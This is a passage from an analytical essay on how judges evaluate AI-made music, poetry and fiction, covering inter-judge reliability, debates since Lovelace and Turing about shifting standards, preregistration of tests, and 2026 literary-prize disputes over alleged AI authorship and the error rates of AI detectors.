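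Some of their disagreements were about the rules. Judge D rejected 17 tunes for rhythm or mode and judge C rejected nine, while A and B were willing to overlook a fault that a player could easily fix. An instruction about small repairs would have removed much of that difference. Other disagreements came from the playback. Judge D had marked one tune as undanceable because the computer's rendering mishandled its opening notes. After hearing the tune without those notes, D ranked it high, and it shared second prize.

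Mood also mattered. Judge B had not picked the winning tune, but said that "in a different mood on a different day" the choice might have gone the other way. When someone reminded judge A of having chosen another tune as a favourite, A replied, "Oh I did! Well not today."

Judges B and C disagreed about the tune that shared second prize with D's because their tastes differed. B considered it the best of the fifty and compared it to the work of a great tune writer. C agreed that it was well put together but would "absolutely not" vote for it, because its shift from major to minor "just doesn't do it for me". Neither judge had made a mistake, and training would not have settled the disagreement.

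A and D also voted for the tune after B praised it, although D had written earlier that its melody went nowhere. They may have learned to hear something in it or deferred to B. Either way, their votes were no longer independent. Amabile's method forbids discussion for this reason. Sturm collected the scores before the meeting and so kept a record of what each judge thought alone.

### Is machine work harder to agree on?

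To compare these panels with experts who judge human work, we have to convert each figure to the reliability of a single judge. If a typical panel of ten reaches 0.7 to 0.9 on human work, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.19 to 0.47 for each judge. The table converts the other results in the same way. These include *CLIN* (2026), in which five annotators judged short Persian literary texts by people and models, and *RAVEL* (2026), in which 36 people with training in writing scored texts by AI models, with two people scoring each text.

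| Work judged | One judge | Ten such judges |
|---|---|---|
| Human work, typical expert panel | 0.19–0.47 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Computer-composed chorale melodies | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Computer poetry | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Persian texts by people and models, overall creativity | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| *New Yorker* and AI stories, number of tests passed | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| AI texts in *RAVEL* | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Agreement between judges on machine work ranges from the bottom of the range for human work to well above the top. The differences seem to depend more on the task than on whether a human or a machine made the work. Judges agree when the form has firm rules, as chorales do, or when the works in a set are obviously unequal in quality. They struggle to agree on short literary texts written with different aims.

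Direct comparisons of how far judges agree on human and machine work are rare and weak. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), annotators agreed slightly more on texts by GPT-3.5 than on human ones. Asano and Bastos's readers were likewise most divided over the human endings, so smooth, conventional machine prose may be easier to agree on. But in *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, agreement also differed between two human authors, with literary experts agreeing more about the accomplished author's very short stories than about the emerging author's. A better test would give the same experts human and machine works with a similar spread of quality and report agreement separately for each. Comparisons are harder in music because, as Lerch and colleagues note, there is no standard way to run a listening test.

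### Taste or carelessness

Judges often disagree because they have stable but different tastes, or because they rate inconsistently when they are tired, hurried or unsure what the question means. These two causes call for opposite responses, and asking judges to rate some works twice helps to tell them apart.

Wine competitions make it easy to measure a judge's consistency, because judges can be served the same wine more than once without recognising it. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, included three samples from the same bottle in flights of 30 wines. Only about 10% of the expert judges kept their scores for the three within a single medal group, and another 10% occasionally scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Since the wine was identical, taste cannot explain these differences. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert”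 Wine Judges?*, suggested a weighted kappa of 0.7 as the minimum for calling someone an expert judge, and fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies met it.

We can express the idea by splitting the error *e* into a judge's lasting taste for a particular work and a passing fluctuation. Different judges share neither part, but the same judge on two occasions shares the taste. Therefore

share due to taste = *r*(same judge twice) − *r*(two different judges) and share due to fluctuation = 1 − *r*(same judge twice),

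where *r* here stands for the correlation between the two sets of ratings. In the invented example below, the panels have the same agreement between judges for different reasons.

| Panel | Two different judges | Same judge twice | Due to taste | Due to fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but divided | 0.30 | 0.80 | 50% | 20% |
| Inconsistent | 0.30 | 0.35 | 5% | 65% |

If a panel is inconsistent, the organiser should clarify the question, let the judges practise on sample works, shorten the sessions and then add judges. If a panel is divided, the organiser should publish the full spread of ratings and say who liked what. More judges would give a more precise estimate of the average taste, but hardly anyone might share that taste. Having judges rate the same item twice is harder with stories than with wine, because a judge may remember the first rating and stick to it. Leaving several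 weeks between the readings helps.

If nobody can rate the works twice, the organiser can check whether encouraging more care changes the result. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015) did this with human-written poems in *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*. Crowd workers rated 30 poems from *Poetry* magazine, 30 from lesser-known magazines and 30 by beginners whose work had not impressed the moderators of an online forum. On one questionnaire, the beginners' poems averaged 1.40 for quality on a scale from −4 to +4, while those from *Poetry* averaged 0.23. Adding test questions and bonuses for attention did not change the pattern. Careless workers would have given all three groups similar scores, so these judges evidently preferred the simpler poems. The preference disappeared when the poems were for children.

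Training can remove real differences of taste along with carelessness. *RAVEL* had the five experts who agreed most with the others re-check all the ratings intended for release. That should catch slips, but it also lets the people with the most conventional opinions make the final decisions. It is safer to drop judges only for failing a check unrelated to taste, such as a question about what happens in the story.

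In the 2020 AI Song Contest, 3,826 members of the public and three expert jurors rated 13 songs that musicians had made with AI. Burgoyne and Koops found that 67% of the public voters rated only one song, and that 69% of their ratings were perfect scores, compared with 8% of everyone else's. Many of these single-song voters were probably supporting their friends, rather than rating by taste or carelessly.

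Voters also differed in severity about twice as much as the songs differed in quality. Because not everyone rated every song, a song that attracted lenient voters had an advantage in the raw averages. Burgoyne and Koops used a statistical model that estimates each voter's severity along with each song's quality. Leaving out the 1,805 voters who gave only perfect scores or only zeros hardly changed the model's estimates. The contest now ranks semi-finalists by an adjusted average of the jurors' scores, according to AI Song Contest's *Jury and Evaluation*.

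The 2020 result had a reliability of 0.90, which is conventionally considered excellent but was enough to separate the 13 songs into only three or four levels of quality. The contest named a single winner, although the top three or four entries were statistically indistinguishable.

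## Setting the standard before the test

Even when judges agree closely about a set of works, others may dispute whether the machine succeeded. Enthusiasts often accuse critics of switching to a new standard once a program does what the critics had said no program could do. Some critics do switch, but others held that standard from the start, and the only way to tell is to look up what they said before the result.

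### What Lovelace, Jefferson and Turing asked for

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published *Notes by the Translator*, on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. She wrote that the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could use. In a later note, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers and held that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She therefore thought a machine might write complex music, but would not have credited the machine with originating it. A listener who accepted the *Illiac Suite* as music 113 years later, but denied that the Illiac had originated it, was making the same distinction.

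The physicist Douglas Hartree revived Lovelace's remark in 1949 to support his objection to newspapers that called computers "electronic brains". According to Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, Hartree left open whether someone might one day build a machine that learns. Turing (1950) agreed with him on that, then answered two stronger versions of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The second was that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. He expected critics to attribute the surprise to a creative act in his own mind, and pointed out that the same is true when a person or a book surprises us. In both replies, Turing questioned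 whether the critic would hold a person to the same standard.

Geoffrey Jefferson, the Manchester neurosurgeon, set a different standard in a London lecture on 9 June 1949. He would accept that "machine equals brain" only when a machine composed concertos or wrote sonnets "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by arranging symbols at random, and knew that it had written them. His standard covered how a work was made as well as the work itself. The *Illiac Suite*, a quartet that followed seven years later, began as random numbers, so it clearly failed this standard, however it sounded. Critics who said so in 1956 were applying a standard set before the test. But Jefferson's conclusion was about minds. He did not argue that a sonnet produced by chance must be bad, so citing him does not justify marking down a poem's quality.

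Turing answered in *The Times* two days later. A mailing-list post, *Newspaper articles about AI in The Times in 1949*, quotes his reply: "I do not think you can even draw the line about sonnets". He added that another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet. He was joking, but taken seriously, the remark would let the machine evade the test, because a poem that only machines can appreciate cannot fail in front of human judges. Jefferson still remembered the quip in a 1960 postscript, quoted in the medical bibliography by Garrison, Morton and Norman, in which he described his lecture as "a protest against jumping to conclusions".

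Turing answered more fully in the 1950 paper. He argued that you could be certain a machine feels anything only by being that machine, and that the same is true of other people. We avoid the problem with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet, as in an oral examination. In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner offers "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy trick.

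The examination has the advantage that a machine can pass or fail it, but it tests understanding, and Jefferson had also asked for feeling. An examiner can't learn from good answers about scansion whether a machine feels grief. Current chatbots answer such questions easily, and people still dispute whether they feel anything.

Turing also predicted that critics would object to a machine's method. He listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love or do something really new. He thought that if someone built a machine that did one of them and explained how it worked, the critics would be unimpressed, because the method was bound to be mechanical and would seem "rather base". He suspected that many of these critics had cared about consciousness all along. If he was right, a critic who objects to the method after a machine succeeds may be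 revealing an old standard rather than inventing a new one. That critic would be more honest than they seem, but the organiser would still have tested for something other than the critic's standard.

### Hofstadter and the mazurka

Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that music programs would produce no new kinds of beauty "for a long time", a claim that a program could prove wrong. He called the idea that a cheap music box might soon produce pieces Chopin or Bach could have written "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". In a passage that *Book Summaries* reproduces, he wrote that a program that composed as they did "would have to wander around the world on its own" and struggle through life.

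This resembles Jefferson's demand, but Jefferson required feeling in addition to the concerto, so no concerto could satisfy him by itself. Hofstadter claimed that a program with no experience of life could write only "forgeries" that imitated the surface of such music. He would be wrong if such a program wrote a good enough piece.

In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter came across a mazurka in Chopin's style, composed by David Cope's program EMI and printed in a book by Cope. He played it several times at the piano. He noticed a few small faults, but the piece "did not feel emotionally empty", and he would not have questioned its expressiveness if he had been told that a person wrote it. He began to doubt his prediction but kept his standard. He thought it would be "cowardly and dishonest" to dismiss EMI as trivial, although he admitted that he would have paid the program little attention if he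 had only read how it worked.

Hofstadter worried that EMI's success might mean that Chopin, or music, or the human mind was much shallower than he had believed. In the abstract of a talk, he asks what meaning a listener should give to human-sounding music composed by a program, when musical meaning seems to come largely from the emotions of whoever conceived the notes. He could ask this without taking back anything he had conceded about the mazurka.

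A less alarming possibility is that some of the feeling Hofstadter heard was Chopin's, since EMI made new pieces from fragments of a composer's own work. Cope had also chosen which mazurka to print. Both points concern whether the program did what people credited it with, so raising them is not changing the standard after seeing the result.

Hofstadter's prediction was also too vague to test well. "A long time" has no end date, and he gave no way to tell a forgery from the real thing. In 1997, at a contest where he presided, an Oregon audience took a piece by EMI for Bach, but a defender of the 1979 view could have called it another forgery. Hofstadter saw this difficulty himself. He wondered whether anyone can separate shallow from deep aspects of style, and imagined people in the distant future still protesting that programs had missed some last tiny part of a composer's essence. EMI also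 could not have disproved his claim about new kinds of beauty, since it was imitating old ones.

### Does news about AI change what people value?

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether reports of AI's progress change people's idea of what is human. They began after noticing that people who discussed AI's victories at the board game Go soon turned to what AI still could not do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

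Researchers listed 20 human attributes, ten that they classed as shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that they classed as distinctive to humans, such as having beliefs, a sense of humour and relationships. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was much smaller for the shared attributes. Around 800 other people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

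Santoro and Monin found this effect across four experiments with nearly 5,000 people. In one, telling participants that AI was improving was enough to produce it. The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, but this did not happen. People who had just read about AI's advances gave more weight to the standards that machines had not met, while still considering logic as essential as the other group did.

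The experiments support only part of the charge against art critics. They measured what people consider essential to being human, but the 20 attributes did not include creativity or making art, and participants did not judge any poems. The results make it plausible that news of a machine's success could lead judges to value sincerity more. To test this directly, researchers would have to ask judges how much different qualities of a poem matter, tell half of them that a machine had achieved some of those qualities, and then ask them all again.

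The participants also took part before ChatGPT made language models familiar. A later study by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* (2024), reports that people who had been introduced to ChatGPT questioned whether the human mind was unique in what it can feel, as well as in what it can do. If that is right, some people respond to AI by giving up the claim that feelings set humans apart, instead of falling back on it.

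### The MFA writers after the reveal

The closest evidence on expert judges comes from the MFA writers, who had often preferred AI text to a fellow writer's in blind judging. A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon invited all 28 to an interview, and 21 accepted. Before the interview, each received 15 pairs of texts. In ten pairs, another judge had preferred an AI text to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI text to someone else's.

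Some of the writers questioned their own criteria. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and perhaps choosing easier prose over something more unusual. Others pointed to the process, and one who revises many times observed that AI can "put out something that's super polished on the first attempt". Others changed their view of AI. One "didn't think that it had progressed to that level of sophistication", and another now thought it wrote, line by line, like "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony".

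Several went further and placed the value of writing outside the finished text. One described writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which people lose when they use AI. Another asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" and began to look for the parts of their own work that no model could copy.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon sort these answers into themes but do not count the writers in each, so their paper shows which kinds of reaction occurred but not how many of the 21 writers changed their criteria. The reactions were probably stronger because the AI had won all 15 of the chosen pairs. In the quality comparisons with prompted models, the experts' majority votes had favoured the human text 82.7% of the time, and a writer who had also seen some of those human wins might have been less shaken. The prepared questions were worded as if the discovery mattered. One, for instance, asked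 what it meant to the writer that an AI could create something compelling.

The experiment has one advantage over most arguments about shifting standards, because the writers put their reasons on paper before they knew the answer. Those reasons concerned voice, imagery, syntax and characters' inner lives, not how many drafts a text had gone through. But the judges had no information about drafts and were asked which text was better written. They may have believed for years that the value of art lies in making it, and had no occasion to say so. Asking them before the judging what makes writing worth reading would have provided a record to compare with the interviews.

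### Telling a revision from an evasion

A new standard is not always a dodge. Santoro and Monin give the example of pocket calculators, which ended the use of mental calculation as proof of intelligence. People had learned that a machine could do sums without being intelligent, so sums had been a poor test. Three questions help to separate this kind of learning from an excuse:

- Did anyone state the criterion before the result?
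- Do its supporters apply it to human work too?
- Could any result satisfy it?

Jefferson's demand for felt emotion does well on timing, since he made it years before the first computer-written quartet. It does less well on equal treatment, because readers rarely ask a human poet to prove that the grief in a sonnet was real. Jefferson's defenders can reply that they have good grounds for assuming the grief is real, because other people have bodies and lives like their own, and that they would withdraw credit from a poet who turned out to have invented it. That defence is reasonable if they would in fact withdraw the credit.

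Whether anything could satisfy Jefferson depends on how strictly we read him. A sonnet alone could not. Nor could a sonnet alone prove that a bereaved brother wrote it, but we can check that in other ways. Jefferson's standard becomes impossible to meet when critics rule out all other evidence as well. *Can machines think*, an early philosophical reply to Turing, holds that if a machine said it had toothache, we would not take this as we would from a person, because such statements imply "a privacy of experience which we refuse to attribute to machines". If we refuse before considering any evidence, no discovery about the machine can count against the refusal. Jefferson's standard is old and honest, but an organiser should not expect a panel's ratings of poems to show that a machine meets it or that the standard is wrong.

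Some of the MFA writers' new standards are fairer than others. The writer who regretted rewarding readability had not stated the new criterion, distinctiveness, beforehand, but could apply it to every text regardless of its author. A model could meet it if judges in another blind test found its prose more distinctive than a person's. This is a fair revision. It leaves the earlier preference on the record and applies to the next test, as when a literary prize changes its rules after a disputed winner.

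The appeal to revision is harder to assess. Someone who believes good writing needs many drafts should think less of a human story that came out right the first time, and more of a model's story if the model wrote ten drafts and criticised each one, which is easy to arrange. Someone who rejects both conclusions cares about something other than drafting, probably that a person wrote the story. That is a legitimate thing to value, but it means no machine could, by definition, succeed. Another of the writers came close to saying so: "you want to always be picking the person".

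One writer judged their own training and the machine by the same criterion, conformity, when they compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American MFA programmes.

Enthusiasts can fail these tests too. An organiser who promised that experts would be unable to identify a program's poems, and then reports that the public enjoyed them, has replaced the original standard with an easier one.

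### What to write down

To prevent such arguments, an organiser can publish a dated plan before collecting any ratings, a practice called preregistration. A plan for testing whether a model's sonnets are as good as a magazine's would need four main entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Which of two sonnets is better written, in the blind judgment of poets and poetry editors |
| Threshold | The model is "as good" if the 95% interval for its share of choices lies wholly between 45% and 55% |
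| Comparison works | Sonnets drawn at random from three years of a named magazine, against sonnets drawn at random from the model's output |
| Meaning of each outcome | See the next table |

The threshold has to be a range because no finite test can show that two things are exactly equal. It also determines how many judgments the organiser needs. If the two sources really are equal, the number that gives an 80% chance of an interval inside the range is about

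*n* = [(1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/0.05]² ≈ 1,050.

Here 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, 1.28 comes from the 80% chance, 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single evenly split choice, and 0.05 is the distance from 50% to either end of the range. With only 450 choices, the number experts made when judging the quality of the prompted models' prose in the MFA experiment, the interval would extend 4.6 points on either side of the score, so almost no result could count as a tie. The formula assumes that every choice is independent, so a test in which each judge compares many sonnets, or many judges compare the same ones, will need more choices.

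| 95% interval for the model's share | What the organiser will conclude |
|---|---|
| Wholly above 55% | These experts think the model's sonnets are better |
| Wholly between 45% and 55% | The two are about equally good |
| Wholly below 45% | The magazine's sonnets are better |
| Crosses 45% or 55% | The test has not settled the question |

The plan should also name one main result. An organiser who puts three questions to both experts and lay judges has six results to choose from. If there were no real differences and the six results were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Critics and enthusiasts would each have a good chance of finding a result that supports their view. If the organiser wants both panels, the plan should state what to conclude if they disagree, as the experts and lay judges did about the prompted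 models.

The plan should also fix when to stop collecting data. Someone who checks the results after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant one will find a difference that isn't there about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Reich and Teeny (2025) avoided this by setting their sample size in advance, at at least 100 people per condition, and collecting no more data once they had begun the analysis. They also made their plans and data public. Fixing the sample size in advance is good practice, but 100 people per condition is far too few to detect a label effect as small as the average one for ChatGPT's writing.

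Some objections that arise later are legitimate, and the plan can allow for them. For example, the organiser might commit to discarding any sonnet found to copy a published one, and to voiding the test if more than a given share of judges recognised the magazine's poems. A plan like this would have given Porter and Machery a rule for handling their accidental Chaucer.

Finally, the organiser can show the plan to a known sceptic and a known enthusiast and ask each to write down which result would change their mind. Scott Alexander's bet on image programs similarly required him to specify the prompts and the number of successes in advance. If the sceptic says that no result would, the disagreement is not about the quality of the sonnets, and the organiser can record that before anyone reads one.

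## Handling doubts about authorship after the verdict

Few prizes have a plan for handling claims, made after the verdict, that a machine made the winning work. These disputes provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because expert juries judged the entries with money and reputations at stake. Juries usually see no label, but most assume the work was made by people, so such a claim changes the assumed label from "human" to "possibly AI".

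### Contests where the use of AI is known

In 2023 the organiser of a youth science-fiction contest in Jiangsu, China, invited Shen Yang to enter an AI-generated story and hid its origin from the judges. AI produced the title, prose, illustrations and pen name over 66 rounds of prompting, and the story won second prize. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, an online list of such cases, notes that 18 stories shared that prize and that 90 of roughly 200 entries won something. The judges evidently placed the story in the top half, but the award was much less significant than the national literary prize it is often mistaken for.

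Jason Allen won a digital-art category at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture made using Midjourney. His entry named the program, but the judges did not know what it was. They later said they would have given him the prize anyway, but this is weak evidence because they had already made their decision in public. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI image and refused the prize, arguing that such images should not compete with photographs. He objected to the image's eligibility and did not dispute the jury's opinion of it.

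In 2024 Miles Astray did the reverse, entering a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. The jury placed it third and the public voted it first. He then revealed its origin, and the organisers disqualified it. The judges had wrongly believed the picture was AI-generated, but they believed the same about every other entry. If the AI label lowered every score equally, the ranking would not have changed, so his success doesn't show that the label had no effect.

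A 2024 student contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is more informative about judges' expectations. It accepted stories by people, by AI and by both together. Park (2026), who headed the panel of three judges, writes in *Creative Writing and AI* that they began by talking about Deep Blue and other contests between people and machines. They wondered whether the AI stories would be clunky, and hoped for a literary equivalent of AlphaGo's surprising move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They then read 41 entries blind and made notes independently before meeting to add up their scores.

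All three felt certain that the story "Being Ashore is a Trap" involved a great deal of AI, but a student had written it without any, over 15 to 30 hours. The four stories by AI alone all finished in the middle of the ranking. The winner, "Stargazers", was a collaboration with Claude 3 Sonnet, but 21 of the 41 entries were too, so a collaboration would have won about half the time by chance. The narrator of "Stargazers" is a robot, and the author asked Claude for a machine-like tone, so a mechanical style that might have counted against another story suited this one.

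The contest shows that experienced literary judges can all agree about whether an author used AI and be wrong. One confident mistake by three people does not establish Park's conclusion that telling human from machine writing is "virtually impossible", and the best readers in Russell's study did far better. Most of the contest's entrants were also novices, whose own prose can be stiff.

Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, for very short fiction, has admitted AI-assisted work for years and counts such entries. In 2026, 491 of 2,107 entries (23%) used AI, as did three of the four winners in the general division. If AI-assisted stories were no more likely to win than others, at least three of the four winners would have used AI only about 4% of the time. But the general division may have had a higher share of AI-assisted entries than the contest as a whole. The figures also show only that people who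 use AI can win, not that AI can write a winning story, because the count covers very different kinds of help. The top story's author apparently used AI only to invent the name of a disease, while another winner said the work felt more like "choosing" than "writing".

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In 2026 the Commonwealth Short Story Prize drew 7,806 entries. Readers and then five judges cut them to 200, then 25, then five regional winners (The Free Press, 2026). The judging was anonymous. "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, won for the Caribbean. In *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize*, Gibbs and Coto (2026) quote a judge who called its language "sublime — precise yet richly evocative".

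Within days, readers on social media claimed the prose resembled ChatGPT's. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, ran the story through the detector Pangram, which classified it as entirely AI-generated. Nazir denied using AI and said childhood memories inspired the story, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month on a review. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) reports that the Foundation interviewed all five regional winners, examined their drafts, time-stamped files and notes, and consulted the judges. The Foundation did not use AI detectors. It was satisfied that AI had not written any of the winning stories, and on 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (Repeating Islands, 2026) reports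 that the chair of the judges, Louise Doughty, called the story original, poetic and deeply moving. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the winners since 2012, ended its partnership with the prize.

### The Caine Prize

A similar dispute followed in October, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". Days later, Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that the story seemed to be AI-generated. She called it "bad--maudlin and full of tired tropes", as quoted in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). The AI detector Pangram had flagged everything except an extract from another writer's poem, according to ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026).

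Kundizeza denied using AI. He said he wrote the story after reading a poem by Vangile Gantsho during a residency in Ghana, and that it drew on his own father's departure from accounting. He also objected to the suggestion that differences from his earlier work were suspicious, saying that writers change styles and improve.

On 11 November, the prize's trustees confirmed the award. Caine Prize's *Press* explains that the investigators interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and that an independent digital forensics specialist analysed the drafts. They found four Word documents, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing in total, and records of the story's development from April to June 2025. They found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story.

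### Quality, authorship and suspicion

In both disputes, people argued about how good the story was, who wrote it and whether the accusation had changed how people read it. They often argued about all three at once, though each question needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Was the verdict on quality sound? | New blind ratings of the winner and other finalists | A detector score or a set of drafts |
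| Who wrote the work? | Drafts, file histories, notes and interviews | How good or bad the work is |
| Did suspicion change how people read it? | Ratings from readers told of the allegation at random | The judges' praise set beside later criticism |

The judges praised Nazir's story, but some critics disliked it. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* quotes the novelist Marlon James, who asked people to forget AI for a moment and consider that a prize had gone to a story containing the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". One of the judges admired the story's imagery. James and the judge may simply have different tastes, as the musicians judging Irish reels did. The Foundation says at least seven people read each winning story, but it has not published their scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nazir won easily or narrowly.

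A finding about authorship would not settle whether the literary judgement was right, since the sentences are the same whoever wrote them. *Compact* argued that the Foundation and *Granta* were both wrong to make the affair about AI. That is fair about the literary judgement, but a prize for people's own writing must also find out whether an entry broke its rules.

Some critics judged the quality of the writing and its authorship at the same time. *The Atlantic* complained that the narrator of "The Blue Fighter" had "all the personality of a chatbot", which faults the characterisation and also suggests who wrote the story. Kevin Jared Hosein, a former Commonwealth regional winner, criticised the metaphors in Nazir's story, then said he always finds AI stories unable to settle on a moment. He may have noticed a real weakness, but a reader who suspects that a machine wrote a story may notice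 every loose metaphor in it and overlook the same fault in a friend's story.

The scholar Lina Abushouk, also quoted by Global Voices, offers another explanation for a resemblance to AI prose. A language model asked for literary fiction set in the Caribbean will produce the most probable version of it, with the landscape, poverty and endurance that readers expect. A person writing within the same conventions could produce similar sentences without using a model. On this account, the judges may have rewarded a formula, but that would be a criticism of their taste and not evidence about who wrote the story.

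### How much a detector result proves

Detectors have improved, and an organiser would be unwise to ignore a good one, but even a low error rate matters when a contest has thousands of entries. The table shows the expected results of running a detector on 7,806 entries, assuming it catches 97% of AI stories (Pangram's rate for the prompted models in the MFA experiment) and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The shares of AI entries are invented.

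| Share of entries written by AI | AI stories flagged | Human stories wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76 | 77 | 49% |
| 5% | 379 | 74 | 84% |
| 20% | 1,514 | 62 | 96% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would be a large improvement, but the detector would still wrongly flag six to eight people.

The last column applies only before anyone has looked at other evidence. Suppose a flagged story has an 84% chance of being AI's, or odds of about five to one. If its author then produces a history of drafts that is 50 times more likely for a person's story than for a machine's, the odds fall to about one to ten, or a 9% chance. This shows how other evidence can outweigh a detector result, but it cannot give a probability for Nazir or Kundizeza. The figure of 50 is also invented, because nobody has measured how often a review of drafts reaches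 the wrong conclusion. The investigators in both cases saw drafts and questioned the authors, while most of their critics had only the finished text.

*The Atlantic* defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had rated all 25 earlier Caine winners as human, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). This is evidence that the detector does not routinely mistake prize-winning African fiction for AI writing, but 25 stories are too few to show that errors are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 11% of such stories would still rate all 25 as human about one time in twenty. Most of those winners also wrote before ChatGPT existed, so they could not have picked up habits from reading AI prose.

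NPR notes that all the authors accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and the chair of the Caine Prize, Ellah Wakatama, calls the treatment of such writers racism. A 2023 Stanford study, which predates Pangram, found that many detectors misclassified writing by non-native speakers of English. Most studies of Pangram have found no such false positives. But a detector with the same error rate for every group can still lead to more false accusations against one group if people check its work more often. If critics check 1,000 human stories by African and Caribbean writers and 100 by British ones, a 1% error rate will produce about ten false accusations against the African and Caribbean writers and one against the British writers.

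Other evidence offered against Nazir was weaker than a detector score. His story has about 28 dashes in 3,385 words, or one in every 121, but that number means little unless we know how often other literary writers use dashes. *Granta* also asked the chatbot Claude whether the story was AI-generated. According to the magazine's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, Claude replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude also picked out passages that did not fit the pattern, and Rausing allowed that its criticism might reflect AI bias. A general chatbot gives fluent reasons for its answer, but unlike a tested detector, it has no known error rate for this task.

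Document reviews can also leave the extent of AI use unclear. The Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien denied that a machine had written any sentence of his novel *C'était ça ou mourir*. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt dropped the novel from their longlist after an investigation, and *Award-Winning AI Literature* records that his publisher cut ties with him after an external review reportedly found AI markers in the files' metadata. The publisher said it still did not know how much AI he had used. Such a marker might come from a grammar check as easily as from a generated chapter.

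Authors can misjudge how much they used AI in their own work. Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, first guessed that about 5% of her novel involved ChatGPT, then revised this to about one page in 143, or 0.7%. She had used it for an AI character's replies, and she kept the prize.

### Why these cases cannot measure the label effect

The contrast between the judges' praise and the critics' scorn does not show that suspicion of AI caused the difference, because critics in a prize dispute choose to comment, whereas a controlled experiment assigns readers to labels at random. Someone who enjoyed "The Blue Fighter" had less reason to post about it than someone who thought it was terrible.

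The two groups also have different tasks. A judge compares a story with thousands of others, many of them probably worse, while a critic examines one story that has already won a prize. The critic may be disappointed because the prize raised expectations, and would then have been just as disappointed if no one had mentioned AI.

Even without doubts about authorship, new readers would tend to rate a winning story lower than the original judges did. The top story in a large contest is usually both good and lucky in its judges. If a panel's average ratings have a reliability of 0.7 and the winner scores 3 standard deviations above the mean, a new panel with the same tastes would, on average, place it only 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 standard deviations above. Anyone who compared the two scores after an accusation could mistake this drop for a label effect.

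Finally, hardly anyone scrutinises the losing entries. The Foundation reviewed five stories out of 7,806, and nobody knows how many of the others involved AI. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the judges tend to favour AI writing, reject it or treat it like any other. The Hoshi award asks all entrants about AI use, so it can at least compare its winners with its entries.

To measure the effect of suspicion, a researcher could give a little-known story to new readers and tell a random half that someone had accused its author of using AI. The author should agree to this beforehand, and the researcher should tell the readers the truth afterwards. "The Serpent in the Grove" would be a poor choice, since many readers will have heard about the dispute.

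### What an organiser should do

Organizers should do most of the work of handling doubts about authorship before the judging. They should specify which uses of AI are acceptable, because "no AI" could rule out anything from a spelling check to a generated plot. Entrants should keep their drafts and notes, and describe how they worked in a separate file that the judges do not see. The Santa Barbara contest required such a file. The shortest writing time offered in its survey was "under an hour". Park came to regret that option because it did not separate two minutes of generation from fifty minutes of work.

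The entry form should also ask entrants for permission to use a detector. Farook (2026) explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the Foundation refused to upload unpublished stories partly because of concerns about consent and ownership. Kejera (2026) points out in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that a critic nevertheless gave the detector Pangram all the prize's winning stories since 2012 without their authors' express permission.

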